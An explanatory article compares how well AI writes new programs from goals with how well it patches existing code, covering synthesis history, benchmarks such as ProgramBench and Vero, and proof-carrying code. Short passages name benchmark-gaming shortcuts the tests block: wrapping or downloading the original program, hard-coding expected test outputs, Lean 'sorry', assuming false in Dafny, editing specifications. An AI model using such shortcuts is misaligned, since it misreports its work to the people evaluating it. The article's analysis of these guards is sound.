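# How far AI can write new programs to a stated goal, compared with patching existing software

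## What counts as writing a new program

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1950s, and for most of that time their systems produced small pieces of code, such as a sorting routine or a formula for a spreadsheet column. Language models now take on much larger jobs, including correcting and extending existing software and writing whole applications from scratch. How well they can write a whole application, and whether that is harder for them than changing existing code, depends a good deal on what counts as a new program.

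A specification can be a logical formula, a set of inputs with their outputs, a step-by-step trace, a natural-language description, a partial program or even another program (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, *Program Synthesis*, 2017). Coding benchmarks also use test suites and numerical scores. A complete logical specification is often as hard to write as the program itself, while prose and examples leave a lot open. A single example that turns "John Smith" into "Smith, J." may fit millions of different programs. *Program Synthesis* also points out that users often don't know the full scope of what they want until they start working with a programmer or a synthesizer, so a large program may not have a finished specification when work begins.

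The journal review *Program synthesis* (2017) uses "program synthesis" in a strict sense, only for systems whose output provably satisfies the specification. A language model that writes code and tries it on a few inputs does synthesis only in the loose sense.

### From circuits to coding agents

One of the earliest versions of the problem concerned circuits. In *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis*, from a 1957 meeting of logicians, Church (1960) asked for a circuit that meets a given logical requirement, or a finding that none exists. Rabinovich and Fattal (2024), in *The Church Synthesis Problem over Continuous Time*, give the modern form. Given a formula φ(I, O) that relates an endless stream of inputs I to an endless stream of outputs O, the task is to decide whether there is an operator F such that φ(I, F(I)) holds for every I. Büchi and Landweber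 found a procedure that works when the operator is a machine with fixed, finite memory. Church had not asked for that restriction, as *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) notes. The field adopted it after the solution appeared.

Programs in the ordinary sense came next, when Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, used a theorem prover named QA3 to write code in LISP, a programming language built on lists. The user defines a relation R(x, y), meaning that y is a correct output for the input x, and has QA3 prove that for every x there is a y with R(x, y). The proof has to construct this y, and the expression it constructs is the program. For the task of sorting two distinct numbers into increasing order, QA3 produced the equivalent of "if the first is less than the second, return the pair, otherwise return it swapped".

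Green had to reformulate the axioms before QA3 could write, in a reasonable time, a program that sorted a whole list. He also did much of the design by hand. He split the job into a merging function and a sorting function, and he supplied the name of the sorting function, its number of arguments and the induction hypothesis. Waldinger and Lee (1969), in *PROW*, used a similar approach and claimed that their system's programs were free of logical errors and needed no debugging.

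Because full logical specifications were so burdensome, other researchers turned to examples. The best-known result is Flash Fill, which Microsoft shipped in Excel 2013. Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe it as a first mass-market product of this kind. The user types one or more samples of the desired result, and Flash Fill finds a program that produces them. It searches only programs written in a small special-purpose language of text operations, and this restriction again made the problem manageable.

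Language models trained on code removed that restriction by accepting ordinary prose. Researchers have since tested them on increasingly large tasks. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) cites a 2021 benchmark for writing single functions and a 2024 benchmark for resolving GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests filed against a shared software project. Its own benchmark requires entire programs. The systems that attempt such work are coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop, using tools to read files, write and run code, and react to the results.

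David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, remarked in 1985 that "automatic programming" had once meant an assembler, which spared programmers from punching holes in paper tape, and had later meant compilers for languages such as FORTRAN. In his view, it had only ever been a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. By that standard, an English prompt may simply be the next such language. The word "automatic" therefore does little to define what counts as writing a new program, and it is more useful to ask how much of the program somebody has already decided before the writer starts.

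### Five tasks, from a patch to an open objective

One example is `logsum`, a small command-line tool that reads a server's log files and prints the number of errors in each hour. Five requests about it leave progressively more to whoever writes the code.

| Task | Example request | Given at the start | Left to the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | "Errors logged at exactly midnight land in the wrong day. Fix this." | The code, and all behaviour except the fault | Finding the fault and a safe change |
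| Feature addition | "Add an option that groups errors by machine." | The code, its structure and its old behaviour | How the new part fits in |
| Rebuilding a reference program | "Here is the compiled `logsum` with its manual. Write source code that behaves identically." | The complete behaviour, which the writer can observe by running the program | Language, structure, algorithms |
| Building from written requirements | "Write a tool that reports errors per hour from our logs. Skip damaged lines." | The behaviour that the text mentions | The design, and every case the text omits |
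| Code scored only by an objective | "Turn a day of logs into at most 20 lines. The score is the share of past outages that engineers can spot from them." | A way to compute the score | The design and the behaviour itself |

A patch corrects existing software, and a feature addition gives it new functionality. A new program starts from an empty workspace, and the writer chooses its design. In the table, this describes the rebuilt `logsum`, the one built from requirements and the one built to a score. All three are also goal-directed code, meaning code written from a request that specifies what must be achieved and leaves the design open. "Goal-directed" describes the request, not whether the software pursues goals when it runs. Goal-directed code is not always a new program. For example, "Halve the memory that `logsum` uses, by any means" is a goal-directed request, but the result is a modified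 version of the old program.

The table orders tasks by what is given, not by difficulty. A one-line patch to the part of a database that handles simultaneous writes can easily be harder than a new 200-line script. The steps between tasks are also uneven. Moving from a feature addition to a rebuild leaves the design completely open but specifies the behaviour more tightly, since the old program shows what should happen in every case. The behaviour starts to become less tightly specified only when the task is given as written requirements.

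Writing a new program is still a different kind of work from patching an existing one. Yang and colleagues describe what a human programmer has to decide before writing the first line of a new program: the language and build system, the organisation of the code, the data structures for its main entities, and the handling of errors. They argue that these choices shape a codebase far more than any individual change does. Someone patching an existing project inherits these choices but must first understand the earlier programmers' work, which the author of a new program doesn't have to do, at least at first. The definitions alone don't show which is harder for a language model.

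A test of whether an agent can write a new program also needs rules against reusing the original. An agent could "rebuild" `logsum` by downloading its source or by writing three lines that call the original. The instructions in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), whose experiments include ProgramBench tasks, forbid finding the source code, wrapping the compiled program and installing the original tool. They cannot prevent a model from reproducing code or designs it saw in training.

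### One cycle of a coding agent

The software around the model is the harness. It supplies the tools, decides what text the model receives and enforces limits. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If the job is to rebuild `logsum`, the first cycle might go like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of the tools that the model may call, a description of the working directory and of what the agent has permission to do there, and the user's request.
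2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. Software converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates new tokens in reply.
3. The reply is either a message to the user or a request for a tool. Here it is a request to run `logsum --help`.
4. The harness runs the command and appends the output, a list of options, to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, whose next reply can draw on that list.

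Later cycles run the old program on a sample log, write a source file, compile it, return the compiler's error message and edit the file. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool request. The loop doesn't check that the program is correct, so any check before the final message comes from a test the model requested.

The prompt grows with each cycle, but a model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output together. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing its items with a shorter list that represents what has happened so far. A patch to `logsum` may be finished before the conversation reaches that length, but a new program of many files will probably require compaction, perhaps several times. The agent then has to work from a condensed record of its earlier decisions or reread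 the files.

### What stands behind a benchmark score

Yang and colleagues built ProgramBench from 200 open-source programs. They compiled each one and removed the source code and tests, leaving only the program and its usage documentation. The agent under test must rebuild the program. It can run the original but cannot read its contents, and it has no internet access. To create new tests, a separate agent ran each original with varied inputs and recorded the outputs. This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. The researchers discarded any test that the original did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. The tests check only outward behaviour, so a rebuild in another language with a different structure can pass them all.

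These tests are hidden from the agent. If it could see them, it might write a `logsum` that stores the expected answers for the test files and can't summarise any others. Hiding the tests prevents that, but they still don't cover everything. *SpecFirst* (2026), which uses the same 200 tasks, reports that the tests run an average of 79.7% of the lines in the original programs. About a fifth of the original code never runs during scoring, so a rebuild could reproduce that code's behaviour incorrectly without lowering its score.

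The headline result can also depend on the pass criterion. A task counts as fully resolved when every test passes. ProgramBench's label "almost resolved" requires at least 95%, which on a task with 770 tests allows 38 failures. If all 38 involved compressed log files, an "almost resolved" `logsum` would be useless to anyone whose logs are compressed. In May 2026 the best model in Yang and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 4.7, fully resolved none of the tasks and almost resolved 3%. They also report the share of tests passed, but warn that it is meaningful only for comparing models and does not reliably track how much of a program works.

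A token budget is the amount of text an agent may process on a task, and benchmarks often set it indirectly. ProgramBench allowed 1,000 steps and six hours per run, but GPT 5.4 averaged only 16 calls and $0.33 per task, against 475 calls and $27.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The step limit can hardly have ended most of GPT 5.4's runs; more likely the model ended them itself. A low score may therefore reflect when a model stops as much as what it could write if made to continue.

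The harness can supply this. Yang and colleagues chose mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, so that differences in score would mostly reflect the models. *Thinking Before Thinking* gives the model a tool that launches parallel agents, which explore, write and test in a shared workspace. Its prompt also defines the score as the number of tests passed, whereas Yang and colleagues use full resolution as the main measure. Two ProgramBench results could therefore differ in harness, budget and criterion, in which case it would be wrong to treat them as a comparison of models.

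Scoring gets harder as the specification gets looser. In a rebuild, the agent can find any output that a test expects by running the original program. An agent given only written requirements can't do this. If the requirements don't say what `logsum` should print for an empty file, a test that expects a particular line will fail programs that reasonably print something else, while a suite that skips every unstated case may pass a poor program. When the only specification is a score, there is no expected output to compare with, so the benchmark's designers have to pick a passing threshold. A `logsum` that puts the entire day's log into 20 extremely long lines might well meet it.

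## What theory says about search, specification and small edits

Green's relation R(x, y) holds when y is a correct output for x. The general problem is to find a program P such that R(x, P(x)) holds for every input x. Green obtained P from a proof, but most later synthesizers search for it by generating candidate programs and discarding those that fail. Simple counting suggests that such a search should find a small edit far more easily than a new program, but this reasoning depends on conditions that real software often doesn't meet.

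### Search guided by counterexamples

The standard small example is a function f that returns the maximum of two integers. The specification requires that f(x, y) ≥ x, that f(x, y) ≥ y, and that f(x, y) equals either x or y. It doesn't include a method for computing the answer. There are infinitely many pairs of integers, so nobody can confirm a candidate program by testing it on every pair.

Counterexample-guided synthesis divides the work between a learner and a verifier. The learner looks for a candidate that is right on a short list of inputs. The verifier is usually an SMT solver, a tool that determines whether a logical formula about numbers or other data can be true. It either proves the candidate right on all inputs or returns a counterexample, an input on which the candidate fails. That input joins the list and the learner tries again. Alur, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Search-based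 Program Synthesis*, give a plausible run that starts from an empty list:

| Round | Candidate for f(x, y) | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | Fails on (0, 1), where it gives 0 |
| 2 | y | Fails on (1, 0), where it gives 0 |
| 3 | 1 | Fails on (0, 0), where it gives 1 |
| 4 | x + y | Fails on (1, 1), where it gives 2 |
| 5 | if x ≤ y then y else x | Correct on every input |

The constant 1 in round 3 is correct on both inputs the learner had at that point. The proof that the final candidate is correct has two cases. If x ≤ y, the output is y, which is at least as large as x. Otherwise, x is larger and the output is x.

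Jha and Seshia (2014) proved in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that a verifier which always gives the learner a minimal counterexample doesn't enlarge the set of problems that the loop can solve. Minimal counterexamples might still save time, since the result doesn't cover how quickly the loop solves them.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) treats this loop as one case of a broader scheme in which a learner queries a source of answers. A coding agent that writes code, runs tests and reads the failures works similarly, but with a much weaker verifier. For example, a program that always returns 1 would pass the tests for a maximum function if the only inputs tested were (0, 1) and (1, 0).

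The simplest learner lists expressions in order of size and tries each one. It can skip an expression that gives the same results as an earlier one on every test input, which saves a lot of work, but the number of expressions still grows exponentially with their size. Better algorithms have still made a large difference. According to Alur and colleagues, every solver in the first annual synthesis competition, in 2014, could produce an expression for the maximum of two numbers, but only one could do so for three and none for four. By 2017 solvers could handle 21 numbers, though the largest case took 2,100 seconds and produced an expression of size 1,621.

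EUSolver, which won the general track in 2017, illustrates one source of such gains. If x is right on some inputs and y is right on all the others, the solver searches for a test that separates the two groups, so it never has to enumerate whole if-then-else expressions.

Reynolds, Deters and colleagues (2015), in *On Counterexample Guided Quantifier Instantiation for Synthesis in CVC4*, use logic to avoid even more of the search. Suppose no output is acceptable for some pair (a, b). Then a is not acceptable, which requires a < b, and b is not acceptable, which requires b < a. These can't both be true, so at least one of a and b is acceptable for every pair. The program can therefore return b if it meets the specification and a otherwise. This shortcut applies only when the specification always uses the unknown function with the same arguments, which excludes requirements such as f(x, y) =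 f(y, x).

### Counting programs and edits

An arithmetic expression with 10 operators that each take two inputs has 11 leaves, the positions that hold a variable or a constant, and there are 16,796 ways to bracket it (the tenth Catalan number). With four types of operator and three leaf symbols, the total is 16,796 × 4¹⁰ × 3¹¹, or about 3.1 × 10¹⁵ expressions. A computer that checked a million per second would need 99 years to check them all.

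Now suppose that somebody supplies one of these expressions and it contains a single wrong symbol. Each of the 10 operators has three alternatives and each of the 11 leaves has two, which makes 30 + 22 = 52 candidates. The number rises quickly as the edit gets bigger:

| Permitted change | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Exactly one symbol | 52 |
| Exactly two symbols | 1,285 |
| Exactly three symbols | 20,070 |
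| Any symbols, same bracketing | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Any expression with 10 operators | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ |

These are counts of written expressions, many of which compute the same function, as x + y and y + x do. Removing duplicates lowers the counts but doesn't change the overall pattern.

The 52 candidates are useful only if one of them is correct. Alur and colleagues point out that no linear expression in x and y equals their maximum. Someone who starts from x + y and may only change it into other linear expressions will therefore never express the maximum, even though each step is easy to check. A programmer whose `logsum` keeps only hourly totals has the same problem when a user asks for errors grouped by machine, because no small change to the printing code can recover information the program has already thrown away.

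Real programs also have many places to make a change. In a program of 1,000 lines, there are about a million ways to replace one line with a copy of another, and about 5 × 10¹¹ ways to make two such replacements at once. A patch that changes five separate places may seem short to a human reviewer but still be hopeless to find by blind search.

### How often changes reuse existing code

Early repair tools dealt with this by limiting where new code could come from. GenProg, one of the best known, copies and rearranges statements from the same program, on the assumption that this can fix many bugs. The plastic surgery hypothesis is the more general claim that changes to a codebase contain snippets that already exist in it, and that a search can find these snippets efficiently.

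Barr, Brun and colleagues (2014), in *The Plastic Surgery Hypothesis*, tested whether changes to a program reuse code it already contains. They studied 15,723 commits (recorded changes to a codebase) from 12 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. For each commit, they looked for exact copies of its lines in the version it changed, ignoring comments and spacing. On average, 43% of a commit's lines were already there. About one commit in ten consisted entirely of existing lines, and 16% contained none.

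The 43% covers all kinds of commits, not only bug fixes. After allowing for size, Barr and colleagues found that new features were about two percentage points more reusable than bug fixes, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had expected new features to contain more novel code. The reuse seems to come from working inside an established project, so a feature addition benefits from it about as much as a patch does. The author of a new program starts with no project to copy from.

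Other projects supplied far fewer of the lines, 9% on average. This figure doesn't measure how much of a new program a language model could reuse, because models train on much more code than a dozen projects and can adapt a line instead of copying it exactly.

The study also had an advantage that no repair tool has, because it started from the finished change and checked whether the pieces already existed. A repair tool has to discover which lines to copy and where to put them, and it must still write the 57% that can't be copied.

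*Do the Fix Ingredients Already Exist?* (Martinez, Weimer and Monperrus, 2014) measured how often commits add only code that already exists in a project's history. In six Java projects, between 3% and 17% of commits added only lines that had appeared before. When the code was split into tokens (single names, numbers and symbols), the range rose to 31–52%. But smaller pieces can be combined in many more ways. The logging library log4j had accumulated 43,313 distinct lines to choose from, while its 14,294 distinct tokens can form about 3.6 × 10⁴¹ sequences of ten.

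Searching for lines only in earlier versions of the same file was a better way to save effort. This shrank the typical log4j pool to 57 lines, and the share of commits that existing lines could cover fell only from 9% to 6%.

Whole changes repeat too, mostly when they are small. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) found in *A Study of Repetitiveness of Code Changes in Software Evolution* that 70–100% of the smallest changes had occurred before. Barr and colleagues, summarising that work, report that the figure was typically below 10% for changes of six lines or more. Their own measure hardly varied with commit size, because it counts each line separately rather than requiring the whole change to match.

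Small and unfinished programs contain less code that a search can reuse in a fix. *RePurr* (2025) deals with repairing young learners' programs, which may lack the piece a fix needs, so its search also draws on a teacher's sample solutions and other students' attempts. A newly started application has much the same problem, so existing code probably helps more as the application grows.

### Many attempts and one checker

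Language models don't search by listing every expression. They propose likely programs, and a user can ask for many proposals. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, this gives 87%. A model that fails 98 times out of 100 can therefore look capable if something picks out a successful attempt. Without that, a user who picks one of the hundred programs at random has a 2% chance of getting one that works.

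The formula also fails if 2% is an average across tasks with very different success rates. If a model always solves 2% of tasks and never solves the rest, making a hundred attempts per task still solves only 2% of them. Real models presumably fall between this case and full independence, since repeated attempts by one model tend to repeat the same errors.

The checker matters at least as much as the number of attempts. Suppose a checker accepts every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts with p = 0.02, it accepts 20 correct programs and 49 wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct only 29% of the time. A better checker or a better model will improve that figure, but drawing another 1,000 samples won't.

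A project's existing tests can detect some of the damage a patch does to old behaviour, although someone may have to write a test for the fault itself. An agent rebuilding an existing program can compare its version with the original. An agent that builds from written requirements has to write its own tests, and if it misreads the requirements it may put the same mistake into both the program and the tests. Machine-checked proofs are a stronger check on generated code, but they too depend on the specification. Evolutionary search with language models also needs a score that separates better programs from worse ones.

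The search space for a new program may be far larger than the space of edits, and p may still be higher for the new program. A synthesizer that drew uniformly from the 3.1 × 10¹⁵ expressions counted earlier, only one of them correct, would have p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and no realistic k would help. But a loosely specified new program has an enormous number of acceptable versions, and a model mostly proposes code that resembles what people write.

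### Undecidability and worst-case cost

No algorithm, however long it searches, can decide for every program and every specification whether the program meets the specification. This follows from Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. For a similar reason, no synthesizer can take every specification and either produce a program that meets it or correctly report that none exists.

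This remains true when the user restricts the form of the program. In syntax-guided synthesis, the user supplies a specification and a grammar that defines which expressions are allowed. Caulfield, Rabe and colleagues (2015), in *What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?*, proved that the problem is undecidable even for a very simple logic, in which all that is known about a function is that equal inputs give equal outputs. It is also undecidable for strings of bits if the program may join two strings.

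The same paper also identifies cases that an algorithm can always settle. If the data can take only finitely many values, a function has only finitely many possible behaviours, and for a common class of grammars an algorithm can determine whether any allowed expression behaves suitably. The problem becomes undecidable again with a more permissive class of grammars.

Undecidability is less of an obstacle when a solution exists and each candidate can be checked, because enumerating the candidates will eventually find one that works. If there is no solution, the search may continue forever, and the user can't tell whether to keep waiting. People who write software usually have good reason to believe the program they want is possible, so they tend to worry more about how long the search will take.

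*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) considers programs that run continuously, receiving inputs and producing outputs, such as a lift controller. It uses specifications written in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "every call is eventually answered". For systems with finitely many possible values, it gives an algorithm that constructs a program that meets the specification whenever one exists, but the running time is doubly exponential in the length of the specification. Later work showed that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. A doubly exponential function such as 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ grows from about 4 billion at n = 5 to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at n = 6.

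Designers often respond by restricting what a specification can say. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) mentions one such form, GR(1), for which a mechanical procedure constructs the system directly from the specification.

These limits also apply to patches. Even after a one-symbol change to an arbitrary program, whether the new version is correct is undecidable in general. Considering only small edits leaves fewer candidates to check, but each check can be as hard as before.

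Worst-case results also don't predict how well a tool will do on the tasks people give it, because they concern a problem's hardest instances and useful programs tend to be more regular. Human programmers face the same undecidability and still write software, generally without proving it correct for every input. Alur and colleagues were encouraged by two other intractable problems, checking finite models of protocols and solving logical constraints, where steady engineering produced valuable tools despite limits on scale.

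The solvers' successes don't show whether they could write whole applications either. Solvers reportedly did best with one function to find, a complete specification and a restricted grammar, none of which a web application provides. The competition format also didn't support recursive functions.

### Errors over many steps

A common argument against long autonomous work is that small errors compound. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. The chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. Writing a new program usually takes more steps than patching an existing one, so this argument implies that it should be much harder.

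The assumption that mistakes are permanent is weak, because an agent often corrects what it has just written after a compiler error or failed test. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, the uncorrected error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and 100 steps succeed with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A ten-step patch with no repair has about the same chance of success, so repair can make up for a tenfold difference in length.

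Repairing errors doesn't remove the effect of length, though. With the same 90% repair rate, a job of 1,000 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. To get back to 90%, the agent would have to catch almost 99% of its errors. So the argument's arithmetic is sound, but how much it limits agents depends on how reliably they detect their errors.

Some mistakes are probably easier to detect than others. A misspelt function name produces an error within seconds. An unsuitable data structure may cause no trouble until the agent has written thousands of lines that rely on it, and by then fixing it is a large job that can introduce new faults. An agent writing a new program makes such choices early, while a patch normally inherits them. But a patch to a badly tested project may do undetected damage. The simple formula leaves out both problems because it treats all steps alike.

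### Deciding what to build and understanding what exists

The discussion so far has taken the specification as given. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that specification and design are the hard part of building software. He separated the essential difficulty of working out a complex set of concepts from accidental difficulties, such as the labour of expressing those concepts in a programming language. If accidental work takes half of a project's time, eliminating it only doubles productivity. Eliminating it would improve productivity tenfold only if accidental work took at least nine-tenths of the time.

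Brooks's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it applies to tools that only help express a finished design. Language models also propose designs, draft requirements and point out cases the user forgot. They can fill gaps in a request by following convention, so someone who asks for `logsum` doesn't need to say that the hours should appear in order.

Conventions don't settle every choice that a request leaves open. If 20 independent choices remain and the agent guesses each one correctly 90% of the time, it gets all 20 right only about 12% of the time, however well it writes code. Some wrong guesses won't matter and the user can correct others, so this calculation, like the compounding argument, isn't a law. But it shows why a well-written program can still differ from what the user wanted. A patch has an advantage here because the existing program has already settled most of those choices.

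Existing code may not record the reasons for the design decisions in it. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the world and why each part is as it is. He thought that documents and source code could not fully convey this understanding. In one case he described, a new team took over a compiler with its code, full documentation and advice from its original developers. The new team proposed extensions that worked around the compiler's structure and would have spoiled it. The original developers saw the problem at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the existing design.

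An agent that opens an unfamiliar repository is roughly in the position of the second team. It can read far faster than they could, and good comments or a record of past discussions will help, but some of the reasons behind the code may never have been written down. An agent that writes a new program at least starts with its own reasons for the design, though it may no longer know them after compaction.

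This supports the view that changing a program can be harder than writing a new one. Existing code narrows both the choice of edits and what counts as a correct one. If another team's script reads the output of `logsum`, adding a column may break that script, although the same column would have been harmless in a new tool. One edit can also require others, sometimes across many files. *CodePlan* (2023) describes a system for handling this. After changing one piece of code, the system works through related pieces that may also need changing, giving the model the earlier edits and the reason for the next one. It then checks the repository, for instance by building it, and uses any errors to start another round of edits.

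Naur recommended that a new team without access to the original programmers discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. Doing so can lose necessary behavior that is easy to overlook. For example, an old `logsum` might contain an odd-looking line that keeps two different hours separate on the night the clocks go back. If nobody remembers why the line is there, the requirements for the replacement probably won't include what it does.

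## Programs generated with a proof of correctness

When a program's requirements are written in formal logic, a checker can confirm that the program meets them on every input. Language models can now write both the program and the proof from such requirements, which is program synthesis in the strict sense. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "vericoding", as opposed to "vibe coding", in which a model works from an informal description and nobody proves anything about the result.

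### One function and its proof

Most of this work uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus adds a verifier to Rust. Both convert the code and its specification into formulas for an SMT solver, the kind of tool also used as the verifier in counterexample-guided synthesis. In Lean, the writer states a theorem about the program and proves it, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of the proof.

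This Dafny method finds the largest number in an array:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
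  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which restricts the method to arrays with at least one element. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which require that no element is larger than `m` and that `m` is an element of the array. Without the second postcondition, a method could return the largest element plus one and still meet the specification.

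In a typical task, the model receives the first four lines and writes everything between the outer braces. That includes the loop invariants, which are statements that must be true before the loop starts and after each pass. Here they amount to "`m` is the largest of the first `i` elements". This is true at the start, when `i` is 1 and `m` is `a[0]`, and each pass keeps it true by checking one more element and updating `m` if necessary. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the array, so the invariants imply the postconditions.

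If the model leaves the invariants out, Dafny rejects the method even though the code is right. Bursuc and colleagues found that models wrote implementations easily and had more trouble with the invariants and proofs.

They gave each model five attempts at most tasks and returned the checker's error messages after each failure. They also had to block shortcuts, so their software rejected answers that used Lean's `sorry` keyword, which stands in for a missing proof, or that assumed `false` in Dafny, which makes everything after it provable. The software also didn't let models edit the specification.

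### Scores on single functions

The vericoding benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues took them from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and library documentation, and translated many from one language into another. They ran their experiments on the 10,868 that survived quality checks. Most tasks ask for one function, and a solution typically takes under 100 lines. These were the results in September 2025:

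| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures are the pooled results on the right, which no single model reached. The Lean row excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications; GPT-5 solved 38% of those.

Success rates differ between the languages even on similar problems. On 172 tasks from one source that exist in all three languages, the pooled success rates were 95.9% in Dafny, 77.9% in Verus and 44.2% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder because the proofs must deal with machine-level details such as integer overflow, and that models' training in Lean has mostly been on mathematics. They also note that a person writing Lean sees the state of the proof constantly, while their models received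 it five times.

Two smaller Lean benchmarks also test whether a model can write the specification. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 tasks and checks a model's specification with an automated prover or, where that fails, with tests. *VERINA* argues that the basic difficulties in Lean are largely the same in Dafny and Verus, but scores can differ widely between languages. When Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications, the best model solved 15.3% of the VERINA tasks in Lean and 76.4% of the Dafny versions.

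*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 161 problems adapted from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. For each problem, the model reads a description in English, writes a formal specification and must prove it equivalent to a hidden one that a person wrote. It must then write the function and prove that the function meets the hidden specification. In the original evaluation, which allowed 600 seconds, the best systems completed the whole process for one of the 161 problems.

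That result is badly out of date. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), coding agents completed up to 59 of CLEVER's 161 problems under the same criterion. Errors in the benchmark caused much of the shortfall. An agent running GPT-5.4 produced proved implementations for 72 of the 78 problems that had a sound reference specification and no other defect. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own specifications and succeeded on 151 of 157 feasible problems in at least one of two runs. That agent also judged whether its specifications were valid readings of the problem descriptions, though the researchers inspected its work. The agents had more time and better tools than the 2025 systems, so newer models don't account for the whole improvement.

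AI systems still struggle with harder single functions. Each VeriContest problem requires a specification, code and proof in Rust. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best previously published result on 687 of these problems was GPT-5.5's 5.51%. The paper's own system reached 7.79%, though with a different budget and tools.

### Proofs across a whole repository

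*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) moved from single functions to 43 multi-module Lean projects. The curators fix the data types, the function signatures and 2,705 specifications, and the agent writes the functions and proves every specification. The curators have therefore already made many of the design decisions that the author of a new program would normally face.

GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fully solved 27 of the 43 projects within 90 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight. Every agent failed on ten of the projects. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but those it missed tended to come in groups that depended on the same invariants, which it had not found. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra might do better.

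In a second version of Vero, Ye and colleagues supplied working implementations and asked only for proofs. GPT-5.5 solved 25 projects in this version, compared with 27 when it also had to write the code. Across all four configurations, agents produced 43 complete solutions when given the code and 39 when they had to write it. Having to write the code made little difference overall, probably because it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. In others, its changes to the code broke proofs elsewhere.

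The programs were small. GPT-5.5's median output was 65 lines of implementation and 1,077 lines of proof. It usually finished the implementation by minute 30 and spent the remaining hour on proofs.

### What a proof leaves open

Suppose a sorting function takes a list `s` and returns a list `r`, and the specification requires only that no element of `r` is larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification. If `r` must also be as long as `s`, the function could return a list of zeros. The specification also needs a condition such as `multiset(r) == multiset(s)`, which requires both lists to have the same elements, each the same number of times. Even with this condition, the specification doesn't limit running time. The specifications in Vero allowed the simpler algorithms, which were correct but less efficient.

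Large programs have the same weakness. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler called Axon that an agent wrote along with proofs. Its main theorems state that any machine code the compiler produces behaves like the original program. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy them, so Axon has another theorem guaranteeing that it produces code for every well-formed program.

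Specifications often contain errors, even when people write them carefully. Thakur and colleagues designed the CLEVER benchmark to exclude specifications that a vacuous solution could meet, but Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. Thakur and colleagues accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the mistake was in expressing the idea in Lean. Fifteen problems, for example, had "and" where they needed "implies". With that mistake, "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest element" becomes "the list isn't empty, and the result is its largest element", which no function can satisfy when the list is empty. Most of the other errors were misreadings of the English description.

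Attempting a proof is an unreliable way to find errors in a specification. It exposed only about half of the flawed specifications in CLEVER, and for most of the others, the agents proved an implementation correct against the faulty specification. Automated testing of the specifications had found defects in only 18 problems. Comparing two independently written specifications found far more.

The rate seems to be lower in the vericoding benchmark, though the check was smaller. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful answers for each language and source and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

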